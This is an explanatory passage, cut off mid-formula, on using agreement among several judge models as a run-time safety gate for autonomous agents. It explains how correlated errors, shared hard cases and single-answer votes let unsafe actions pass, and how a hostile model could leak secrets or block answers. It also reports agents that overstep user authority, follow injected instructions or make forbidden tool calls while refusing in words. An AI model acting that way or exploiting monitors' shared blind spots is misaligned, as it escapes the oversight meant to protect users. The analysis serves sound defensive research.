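# Limits and negative results of using agreement between AI models as a safety check on autonomous agents

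## What is a consensus safety gate, and why might agreement make an agent safer?

A consensus safety gate is a check on an autonomous AI agent that lets a proposed action run only if enough reviewing models approve it. The agent is a language model, a system trained to produce text, that a developer has connected to tools for running commands, editing files, querying a database or changing the settings of a cloud service. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, which ordinary software then carries out. The action exists only as text until the software runs it, often for well under a second. Checking it during that time can prevent harm that may be impossible to undo later, such as a deleted backup or a leaked password.

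### From proposal to execution

The following example is invented but modelled on the opening case in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), which proposes a design for such a gate. An online shop uses an agent to look after its servers. The order database keeps timing out, and an engineer asks the agent to fix it. The agent reads the logs, concludes that the firewall is blocking legitimate traffic, and proposes to open the database to every address on the Internet. The real cause is a routing fault, so the change would not stop the timeouts, but it would expose the customer records to strangers. A check on syntax or access rights would find nothing wrong, because the command is well formed and the agent has permission to edit firewall rules.

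With a gate in place, the agent cannot run the command itself. It submits a proposal stating the exact change and its purpose, along with the logs and settings it relied on as evidence. Several reviewers read this material and return separate verdicts. A short piece of ordinary code then combines the verdicts using a fixed rule, which determines whether the action runs, is blocked, or is referred to a human for a decision (*escalation*).

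He and Yu add two precautions. First, each vote carries a cryptographic signature covering the exact proposal, the evidence and the current state of the system, so nobody can reuse approvals for a harmless change to authorize a different one. Second, only the gate holds the credentials needed to make changes, because an agent with its own credentials could bypass it.

A reviewer can be a *judge*, a language model that reads a proposed action or answer and returns a verdict. It can also be a *rule layer*, a deterministic check that uses no model output, such as pattern matching on the text of a command. The rule layer that Yang (2026) tested in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* consists of 174 patterns. For the firewall, one pattern could look for "0.0.0.0/0", the standard notation for every IPv4 address, and it would catch the agent's proposal every time. But it would miss the same change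 written as two halves of the address space, unless someone had written a pattern for that too. A judge might well recognize that the two versions are equivalent, but unlike a pattern, it can be misled by a persuasive explanation.

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is an unsafe action that it fails to stop, and a *false alarm* is a safe action that it blocks or sends to a human. A judge that answers "ask a human" about a dangerous command has caught the danger only if a human is there and pays attention. Yang reports every result both ways, counting such escalations once as catches and once as misses. One judge in those tests escalated 47 of 560 dangerous actions, and counting these as misses raises its miss rate by about eight percentage points.

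### Why check at run time at all

Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, but that training may not prevent the firewall change, because nobody requested anything harmful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the gate in the company's coding agent, lists four ways an agent comes to do something dangerous. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user authorised, make an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, follow instructions planted in text it reads (prompt injection), or pursue a goal of its own. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much with the first two.

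Even when a model refuses a harmful request in words, it may still attempt the action. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six frontier models in 17,420 runs with mock tools. All six sometimes refused a request in their final reply after already attempting the forbidden call. There were still 219 such cases under system prompts that told the models to verify authorisation first. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests that a model had refused in chat and posed matching requests with tools attached. Across five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 10% to 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The tool versions named particular tools, so wording may explain some of the difference. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of the harmful calls that models made came with a genuine refusal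 in the text of the same turn.

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, build a general argument on failures of this sort. They argue that training optimises a model against a learned stand-in for human preferences, on a finite set of examples, and that the resulting tendencies can fail silently, whereas a permission rule in the surrounding software fails visibly and an engineer can patch it the same day. They take their remedies from computer security: denying actions by default, routing every action through the check, and never depending on one layer. They coded 52 public incidents from March 2016 to January 2026 and judged that a working runtime layer would have fully prevented 40 of them and softened another 11. These are their own estimates, made with hindsight, which makes a missing safeguard easier to specify.

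They also consider the objection that a sufficiently capable system would get around external limits, so alignment must come first. They answer that such a system could also deceive its developers during evaluation, which makes alignment alone insufficient. That is a reasonable reply, but it does not show that the external limits would hold.

The argument for checking at run time also does not yet justify having models do the checking. A sandbox or a permission rule works the same way however the model was trained, but a judge is itself a trained language model and is open to the same silent failures, even at run time.

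That case rests mostly on the weakness of the alternatives. Rules cannot weigh context. People can, but they stop looking: Anthropic's engineers found that users accept 93% of permission prompts. In the study that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes, 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among their prompts, and 13.6% of them caught it. The company's classifier, a single judge, blocked 89% of the same commands. (The testers were working in a mock environment with nothing of their own at stake, and the company was evaluating its own product.)

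A single classifier can beat an inattentive human and still miss many dangerous actions. Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission for that particular action. An obvious next step is to have more than one model judge each action.

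### Three ways of counting the votes

Under *unanimous approval*, any reviewer can block an action, so an unsafe action passes only if every reviewer wrongly approves it. Under *majority* rule with three reviewers, an unsafe action passes if two wrongly approve it, even if the third objects. The advantage of majority rule is that a single overcautious reviewer cannot block a safe action.

A *weighted vote with vetoes* falls somewhere in between, and its failures are harder to see. In He and Yu's prototype, each judge has a role, such as security auditor or database administrator, and a weight. An approval counts as the weight times a confidence score, which the system calculates from the judge's track record and other signals instead of simply accepting the confidence the model reports. The approvals must add up to a threshold that rises with the stakes. A judge in a critical role can also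 veto a change if its confidence is high enough. In their own tests, the prototype approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single validator.

In a made-up version of the firewall case, the security, database and cost reviewers have weights 3, 2 and 1, the approval threshold is 2.4, and a veto requires confidence of at least 0.7. The database reviewer approves with confidence 0.9 and the cost reviewer with 0.8, which gives 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, enough to clear the threshold. The security reviewer objects. If its confidence is 0.9, the veto holds and the gate blocks the change. If its confidence is 0.6, the objection has no effect, because rejections subtract nothing from the total, and the change exposes the database to the open Internet. An unsafe action passes this gate only if mistaken approvals reach the threshold and every reviewer with a veto either makes the same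 mistake or objects with too little confidence to use it.

### Consensus in the other sense

"Consensus" and "quorum" have a different meaning in distributed computing, where protocols such as Paxos, Raft and PBFT keep copies of a system on different machines consistent. Every copy must apply the same commands in the same order, even if some machines crash or, in PBFT's case, send false messages. The guarantees are exact. A system of the PBFT kind with 3*f* + 1 machines tolerates *f* faulty ones. But the machines agree only on which command comes next and don't check whether it is wise. In an example from He and Yu, an agent deletes a database's only restore points. A consensus protocol would carry out the deletion on every copy.

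The arithmetic does not show that four judges can tolerate one bad one, because it assumes that no more than *f* machines will be faulty at once. That assumption depends on machines failing separately, and judges may not. Such a protocol also could not detect any malfunction in a judge that approves the firewall change. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) identifies another mismatch. Classical protocols rely on quorum intersection, which means that any two groups large enough to decide share a member. This prevents the system from committing to two contradictory results. Language models can revise their answers as they reason, so several of them may agree briefly and then disagree.

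### The multiplication argument

Simple probability supports using a panel of judges. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of unsafe actions, and the gate requires both to approve. If their errors are independent, the second judge misses 10% of whatever got past the first, so together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. A third such judge would bring that down to 0.1%. When errors are independent, the *joint miss rate*, the share of unsafe actions that every reviewer in a gate misses, is the product of the individual miss rates. Yang, who set out to test this reasoning, calculates from measured rates that a rule layer that misses 13.4% and a judge that misses 10.5% should together miss about 1.4%.

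False alarms move the other way. Under unanimous approval one mistaken objection stops a safe action, so if each of *n* judges raises a false alarm on a share *f* of safe actions, the gate stops 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ of them. With both error rates at 10% and all errors independent, the arithmetic gives:

| Gate | Errors needed for an unsafe action to pass | Unsafe actions that pass | Safe actions that the gate stops |
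|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Two judges, unanimous | 2 | 1% | 19% |
| Three judges, unanimous | 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Three judges, majority | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The same tradeoff appears in reverse in Anthropic's deployed classifier, which blocks an action only if a quick first pass and a slower second pass both flag it. The first pass alone stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones from real sessions. Requiring the second pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to the 17% above. Requiring agreement always reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so it matters a great deal whether a gate requires agreement to act or to block.

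Condorcet worked out the mathematics behind the table's majority row in 1785, and O'Leary (2013), in *Models of Consensus for Multiple Agent Systems*, applied it to an earlier generation of software agents. O'Leary also observed that a lack of consensus means at least one agent is wrong, but complete agreement does not guarantee that any agent is right. Agreement makes an agent safer only if four further conditions hold.

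The judges must be competent. If each is independently right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time and a majority of nine 90.1%. If each is right only 30% of the time, those figures fall to 21.6% and 9.9%, so adding judges makes the result worse. Requiring unanimous approval is more forgiving of weak judges, because an extra judge can only add objections. But a judge that approves everything adds none, and its overall accuracy could still be very high if nearly all proposals are safe. When unsafe proposals are rare, even an accurate judge can raise many false alarms. If one proposal in ten is unsafe and a judge is right 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe proposals, then out of 100 proposals it flags nine of the ten unsafe ones and nine of the 90 safe ones, so half its alarms are false.

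The information must be true. If the log in the firewall case wrongly records that the database holds only test data, three careful judges can reason well from it and all approve.

A miss rate of 10% applies to the labelled actions it was measured on, so those actions must resemble the ones the gate will review in use. Yang's test actions were written in advance, and nobody adapted them to get past the gate. Yang warns that the results offer no assurance against an attacker who exploits mistakes that all the reviewers share.

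The judges' errors must also be independent, meaning that the second judge is no more likely to miss an unsafe action when the first has missed it. But both may have learned from the same web pages that a timeout usually means a blocked port, and so make the same mistake when the cause is different. Suppose each judge misses 10% of unsafe actions. If their errors are independent, both miss the same action 1% of the time. If the second judge misses half of what the first missed, the joint miss rate is 5%. If it misses all of it, the rate is 10%, and the second judge adds false alarms and running costs without catching any more unsafe actions.

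## How much protection is left when the models' errors are correlated?

A simple model describes cases between judges that err independently and judges that err on exactly the same actions. Suppose that, with probability ρ, a shared cause, such as a tendency to read every timeout as a blocked port, determines the verdict on an action. All the judges then return the same verdict, which is a miss with probability *p*. With probability 1 − ρ, there is no shared cause, and each judge misses independently with probability *p*.

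Under unanimous approval, *n* judges that share a verdict let an unsafe action through with probability *p*, however large *n* is. When they err separately, the multiplication argument applies and the probability is *p*ⁿ. Weighting the two cases gives

joint miss rate = ρ*p* + (1 − ρ)*p*ⁿ

If each judge misses *p* = 10% of unsafe actions and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.4, three judges together let through 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.001 = 4.06%, about forty times the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent. Nine judges let through 4.00%, only 0.06 percentage points less, and adding more cannot bring the rate below ρ*p* = 4%.

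The extra judges still raise false alarms. If each judge flags 10% of safe actions and these errors are correlated in the same way as the misses, the gate stops 20% of safe actions with three judges and 41% with nine. Under this model, a developer who wants fewer misses has to lower ρ*p* by finding judges that miss less often or whose misses are less correlated.

### Phi and effective votes

The usual measure of how alike two judges are is phi (φ), the correlation between their errors. If the judges miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of unsafe actions, and both miss a share *p*₁₂, then

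φ = (*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The numerator of φ is the rate at which both judges miss, minus the rate expected if their errors were independent. When both judges miss at the same rate *p*, the denominator is *p*(1 − *p*). Under the common-cause model, the numerator is then ρ*p* + (1 − ρ)*p*² − *p*², or ρ*p*(1 − *p*), so φ equals ρ. We can therefore estimate ρ from two judges' verdicts on a set of labelled unsafe actions by counting how often each judge misses and how often both do.

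When misses are rare, a moderate phi can mean a large loss of protection. For the earlier pair of judges, a joint miss rate of 5% instead of 1% gives a phi of only (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.44. Phi also can't reach 1 when the error rates differ. In Yang's calculation, the rule layer misses 13.4% and the judge misses 10.5%, so phi is at most about 0.87, even if the rule layer misses everything that the judge misses.

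*Effective votes* restate the same correlation as a number of judges. Score each judge 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The share of *n* independent judges that err has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance grows to *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. A smaller panel of independent judges has that same variance when its size is

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

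At ρ = 0.4, three judges are worth 1.67 votes and nine are worth 2.14. The number can never exceed 1/ρ, here 2.5.

Putting the number of effective votes back into the multiplication argument is a mistake. For the nine judges, raising 10% to the power of 2.14 gives a joint miss rate of about 0.7%, while the common-cause model gives 4%. Effective votes measure how much the panel's average varies, but a unanimous gate depends on how often all the judges err at once, which can differ widely between panels with the same number of effective votes.

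### What holds whatever the dependence

When an action needs every judge's approval, an unsafe action gets through only if all the judges miss it. The joint miss rate therefore can't exceed the lowest individual miss rate, and it can be as low as zero if no unsafe action is missed by every judge. (In general, the lower limit is the sum of the miss rates minus (*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of judges, or zero if that is negative.) If we know only that three judges each miss 10%, their joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. Assuming independent errors gives 0.1%, but the individual miss rates give no reason to prefer that value to others in the range.

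For safe actions the range runs the other way. Three judges with 10% false alarms each will stop between 10% and 30%.

When judges' errors are correlated, a majority vote can miss more unsafe actions than any single judge. Suppose judges A and B both miss one 5% of unsafe actions, B and C both miss a different 5%, and A and C both miss a third 5%. Each judge misses 10%, but the majority vote misses 15%. Requiring all three judges to approve an action would block every unsafe action, because none is missed by all three.

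Measuring how often pairs of judges miss the same action still leaves a wide range for how often all three do. If each of three judges misses 10% and every pair has φ = 0.4, each pair jointly misses 4.6%, and all three together might miss anything from 0% to 4.6%. The common-cause figure of 4.06% lies near the top of that range because the model assumes that a shared cause affects either every judge or none. To find out what a panel of three lets through, one has to count the actions that all three missed.

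### Hard cases are enough

Judges' errors can be correlated even without a common cause such as shared training data. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that judges chosen independently will miss the same things if some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee were working at NASA on programs for applications such as flight control, where engineers hoped that several independently written versions would rarely fail together.

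Their argument carries over directly to judges. Let θ(*x*) be the difficulty of an unsafe action *x*, meaning the share of all the judges one might have picked that would miss it. The average of θ over all unsafe actions is the ordinary miss rate *p*. Now pick two judges independently and show them the same action. The chance that both miss it is θ(*x*)². Averaging over actions gives the average of θ², and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. So

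P(both miss) = *p*² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every action is equally difficult to judge. Otherwise it is positive, and the probability that two judges both miss an action is greater than *p*², even if the judges have no connection to each other.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins. In one set of conditions each coin has a 0.4 chance of tails, and in another each has a 0.6 chance. If the two sets are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails with probability 0.26, not the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent. The probability is higher because both coins are tossed under the same conditions, even though neither affects the other.

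Suppose two judges each miss 5% of the easier 90% of unsafe actions and 55% of the hardest 10%. Each judge's overall miss rate is 10%, so both would miss 1% of unsafe actions if their errors were independent. Instead, both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%, more than three times as many, and nearly all of these shared misses are among the hardest 10%.

Dividing the variance by *p*(1 − *p*) gives φ, which is 0.25 here. The common-cause model is a special case in which some actions have difficulty 1, some 0 and the rest *p*. The table compares the two patterns of error at the same φ when approval must be unanimous.

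| Judges | Independent errors | One tenth of actions hard (φ = 0.25) | Common cause (φ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.25% | 3.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 0.05% | 2.5% |

The patterns are indistinguishable with two judges but differ by a factor of more than fifty with nine. Adding judges soon stops helping if some actions fool all of them. If the hard actions are only more difficult to judge, more judges keep helping, though far less than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation number could capture these differences, and the table supports their doubt.

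Past some point, adding judges to a majority vote can raise the miss rate. In the same example, the miss rate falls from 10% with one judge to 6.4% with three and 6.0% with five, then starts to climb back towards 10%. It climbs because each judge is more likely to be wrong than right on the hard tenth of cases, so adding judges makes a wrong majority more likely there. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's own examples, the best size is seven versions.

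When the target failure rate is very low, even mild variation in difficulty between inputs can greatly increase the number of versions needed. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and even the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. Five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but with the variation in difficulty it takes seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee made up these distributions because they had almost no data on real ones. Their result is also an average over many possible choices of programs, so a particular pair may do better than the formula predicts and may even have no failures in common.

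Improving the judges can make their errors more correlated. If developers retrain them until the miss rate on the easy 90% falls from 5% to 1%, but the miss rate on the hard 10% doesn't change, each judge misses 6.4% overall instead of 10%. The joint miss rate for two judges falls only from 3.25% to 3.03%, and φ rises from 0.25 to 0.44. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

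What if the judges don't find the same things hard? Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that people develop by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

P(both miss) = *p*ₐ*p*ᵦ + Cov(θₐ, θᵦ)

The covariance between two methods' miss rates can be negative. If type A judges have trouble with one tenth of actions and type B judges with a different tenth, at the same rates as before, they jointly miss 0.75%, which is less than if their errors were independent. If half of their hard actions coincide, they jointly miss 2%, and if all of them do, 3.25%, as before. When difficulty varies equally under both methods, the covariance can't exceed the variance, so no pairing does worse than using the same method twice.

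In a consensus gate, two judges from different companies are diverse only if they find different actions hard to judge, and a different model name is weak evidence of that. There is better reason to count a rule layer as diverse, because it matches text patterns, and a persuasive explanation doesn't change whether a pattern matches.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of the independence assumption comes from *N-version programming*. Separate programmers each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes a vote. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. The technique was used mostly in safety-critical work because *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one, but people have returned to it now that language models make programs cheap to write.

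Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students each write a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Nine students were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. They all worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the shared faults Knight and Leveson were looking for. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

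Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst got more than 99% of the inputs right. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Two inputs each caused eight programs to fail. According to the paper's table of shared failures, one Virginia program failed 323 times in the million runs, and a particular Irvine program also failed on every one of those inputs. If their failures were independent, the two would be expected to share about 0.3 failures.

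The faults help to explain this. Some programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line by checking the angle between them. That angle can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results at limited numerical precision. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. In a questionnaire, the programmers had also named very similar parts of the problem as the hardest, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

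Defenders of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students, disputed Knight and Leveson's result. They argued that the student programmers in the experiment had worked casually on a small problem, with too little testing and no proper protocol for communication, and that UCLA's own experiment had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

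The UCLA team and Knight and Leveson disagreed largely about what to count. The UCLA team counted identical faults in the code and found one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that the reliability of a vote depends on whether failures coincide, and that different faults can cause coincident failures. Many of the coincident failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

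The reply is convincing on this point, and the same problem can arise in consensus gates. Two judges may approve the same dangerous command for different reasons. Comparing their explanations would make the judges look diverse, but the command would still run.

The critics had a stronger case about scope. The programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and the students who wrote them mostly had less than a year's outside experience. Knight and Leveson had conceded in 1986 that the result might not extend to other applications. By 1990 they could cite a second experiment. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reported that the programs in this experiment also did not fail independently. Four universities had produced 20 programs for it by a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics had worked on it.

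Voting can still be worthwhile when errors are correlated, and neither experiment showed otherwise. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single program had an average failure rate of 0.0007, while a vote among three had a failure rate of 0.00004, about seventeen times lower. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the three-version rate would have been about 0.000001, so a safety calculation that assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of nearly forty.

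Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modeling software design diversity* (2001), found clear evidence that using diverse versions of a program adds some reliability, but no agreement about how much, and said it remained hard to tell how reliable a given system is. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that at the extreme reliability needed for life-critical systems, no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently.

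To show with 95% confidence that three judges jointly miss no more than 0.1% of unsafe actions, a tester must run them on about 3,000 representative unsafe actions without a single joint miss. Showing that each judge misses around 10% takes only a few hundred actions, which helps explain why people measure the judges one at a time and multiply their miss rates.

A consensus gate also has one disadvantage compared with N-version software. Two programs can fail on the same input with different wrong outputs, so the voter can detect a disagreement. Judges that can only approve or block can miss an unsafe action only by approving it, so when they all miss one, they agree and the gate detects no problem.

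### Can eleven agents tolerate a correlation of 0.99?

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious claim for voting among language models. Their system breaks office work into small tasks, gives each task to several models and takes the most common answer. Its target, taken from manufacturing, is at most 3.4 defects per million. If each agent errs 5% of the time and all errors are independent, a majority vote among thirteen agents produces about one error per million, well below that limit.

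Patel and colleagues recognise that errors may be correlated, and they analyse the effect with the common-cause model. Write *P* for the error rate of the vote when all errors are independent. Their bound is

system error ≤ (1 − ρ)*P* + ρ*p*

From this they conclude that eleven agents with 5% error can meet the target at a correlation of up to about 0.99. That can't be right, because at that correlation the agents nearly always share a single outcome, so the vote should be barely better than one agent. The bound gives 0.99 × 5% plus a negligible remainder, which is about 4.95%, or 49,500 errors per million.

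The slip is in the algebra. Let *T* be the target, 3.4 per million. Setting the right-hand side of the bound equal to *T* and solving for ρ gives

ρ = (*T* − *P*) / (*p* − *P*)

In the January 2026 version of the paper, the numerator is *p* − *T*. The resulting expression equals one minus the correct answer, so it gives the share of the time that the agents must err *independently*. The paper presents this as the correlation they can tolerate. For eleven agents, the printed formula gives a value very slightly above 1.

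With the correct formula, eleven agents have an error rate of 5.8 per million even when their errors are independent, which is over the target. This agrees with the paper's theorem that thirteen agents are necessary. Thirteen agents meet the target only if the correlation between their errors is no higher than about 0.00005.

Patel and colleagues report correlations of 0.42 between runs of the same model, 0.18 with more random sampling, and about 0.08 between models of different families. At 0.08, the bound allows an error rate of 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. That would still be a very useful twelvefold improvement on a single agent, but it is more than a thousand times the target rate.

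The bound can also be too low, because it assumes the all-or-nothing pattern of the common-cause model. In the earlier example, where one tenth of actions are hard, it gives 4.6% for a majority of three, but the true figure is 6.4%.

The paper reports 3.4 errors per million in tests on three kinds of office work. Showing a rate this low with 95% confidence would take about 880,000 checked actions with no errors, and the description of the experimental set-up doesn't give the number of actions.

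The design calls in more agents, up to thirteen, only when the first five disagree too much, so a mistake that all five share never brings in the others. Even with fully independent errors, at least four of the first five agents would be wrong on a yes-or-no question about 30 times in a million, which is nine times the target. Patel and colleagues also assume that agents that err will tend to give different wrong answers, and they cap the chance of identical errors at one divided by the number of possible wrong answers. This is reasonable for extracting a sum from an invoice, but a choice between approving and blocking has only one wrong answer, so the cap is 1 and has no effect.

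The paper acknowledges that voting removes random errors but can't correct a bias that all the agents share. The corollary about 0.99 makes it easy to miss how much depends on this limitation.

### A guarantee that does not need independence

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses harm that no judge could find by inspecting a model's output. A model can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking image, or a security hole in a long program, in ways that are provably undetectable from the output alone. The output's probability can still reveal the harm, because a model that is encoding a secret assigns a high probability to one particular output that honest models would almost never produce.

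In consensus sampling, the models generate the output instead of voting on one. The procedure takes *k* models, the number *s* of them that the user is willing to assume are safe, and a maximum number of attempts *R*.

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and have it generate a candidate.
2. Compute the probability that each of the *k* models assigns to that candidate.
3. Average the *s* smallest of these probabilities and divide by the average of all *k*. Accept the candidate with a probability equal to this ratio.
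4. If the candidate fails, start again. After *R* failures, return nothing.

In the firewall case, suppose one of three models has a hidden fault and proposes opening the database to the Internet with probability 0.6. The other two would propose it with probabilities 0.001 and 0.002. With *s* = 2, the two smallest probabilities average 0.0015 and all three average 0.201, so the procedure accepts the proposal less than 1% of the times it comes up. If all three models gave a proposal the same probability, the procedure would always accept it.

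The risk of an unsafe output is guaranteed to be at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. In any one round, the chance of returning a particular output is the chance of generating it (the average of all *k* probabilities) times the chance of accepting it (the average of the *s* smallest probabilities divided by the average of all *k*). The product is the average of the *s* smallest probabilities, which can't be more than the average over the *s* safest models, whichever ones those are. Adding this up over the unsafe outputs and over at most *R* rounds gives the bound. In the firewall example with *R* = 5, the dangerous proposal gets through at most 0.75% of the time.

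The proof for consensus sampling doesn't require the models' errors to be independent or "unsafe" to be defined in advance, but the guarantee is modest. If every model has a 10% risk, the bound for a single round is also 10%. Similarly, the limit for a unanimous panel, without any assumptions, was the miss rate of its best judge. The guarantee protects against a minority of bad models but doesn't cover errors that the good models share.

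Kalai and colleagues distinguish the same two kinds of attack. For a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) to succeed, an attacker must plant the same one in more than *k* − *s* models. The method helps much less against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, because the same jailbreak often works on many models at once.

How often the procedure abstains, or returns no output, depends on the overlap between the safe models, meaning the probability they place on the same outputs. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of abstaining after *R* rounds is at most 0.9 to the power *R*. This limit is 35% for ten rounds and 12% for twenty, but each extra round also loosens the bound on risk. If the safe models never produce the same outputs, the procedure can be perfectly safe by always abstaining.

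The bound on risk holds for any *s*, provided that at least *s* models are safe, but the bound on abstention needs a safe majority that overlaps. With *s* = 1, a single hostile model can block every answer by assigning zero probability to whatever the others would say. The method does not help establish how many models are safe, and Kalai and colleagues say that the assumption that enough of them are safe is not justified in itself. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), also assumes more safe models than unsafe ones, and adds a step that identifies models as unsafe for a particular task and excludes them from the group decision.

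The experiments so far are small. In one, Kalai and colleagues used an open image model to produce pictures for 30 prompts, with two ordinary sources and a third that hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a doctored picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 attempts, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 12%. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. However, the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped as much as possible. Different language models writing long texts may overlap very little, and the overlap can shrink exponentially with length. Short outputs in a fixed format are more promising, so the method may suit tool calls better than essays.

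The guarantee also covers only one response at a time. With *R* = 3, a hostile model can leak at most two bits per response. The hidden card number took 67 bits, so after 34 responses the bound no longer rules out a complete leak. An agent can make that many tool calls in a single task.

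## How often do different language models make the same mistake?

Most of the evidence on shared mistakes comes from multiple-choice exams, because many models have been tested on the same ones and the exams have answer keys. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions with up to ten options each. For each pair of models, Bradley counted how often they chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. All 666 pairs matched more often than they would have by picking wrong options at random.

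In the median pair, both models got about 4,600 of the same questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong answer on only about 17% of them. With nine wrong options, they would match by chance 11% of the time. The difference is 13 standard deviations, but that figure grows with the number of shared errors as well as with the strength of the effect, so it doesn't mean the models are near copies of each other.

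### Where the 60% figure comes from

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. This often-quoted figure applies to one of the paper's three datasets, HELM, a Stanford leaderboard on which 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Two models that picked at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time.

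On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Their average agreement was 42%, against 13% by chance. That is over three times the chance level, while the better-known figure is just under twice. The 42% is also far above Bradley's figure, although both use MMLU-Pro. The difference from Bradley's result may come from the choice of models or from the way they answered, since the leaderboard takes the option to which a model assigns the highest probability.

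In the third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions on a scale of one to ten. This task has no wrong options that two models could both choose, so Kim and colleagues correlated the differences between the models' ratings and human ratings. A typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, which isn't comparable with the two percentages.

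For a gate whose judges can only approve or block, what matters is how often two models are wrong at the same time, and none of these agreement rates measures that. The rates are more useful as a clue to why models make the same mistakes, since models that were just guessing at hard questions would spread their answers across the wrong options.

One of Kim and colleagues' simulations is closer to a safety check. Twenty firms each use a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job, then interview the top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. With language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the excess isn't all error.

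### Judges favour models that resemble them

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two unrelated models that each score 90% will agree on at least 81% of the questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to correct for this:

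CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To get the observed agreement on a question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. This is the chance that they would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The overall figure is the average across questions. If the models give the right answer average probabilities of *a*₁ and *a*₂, and each question has *k* options, then

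chance agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1)

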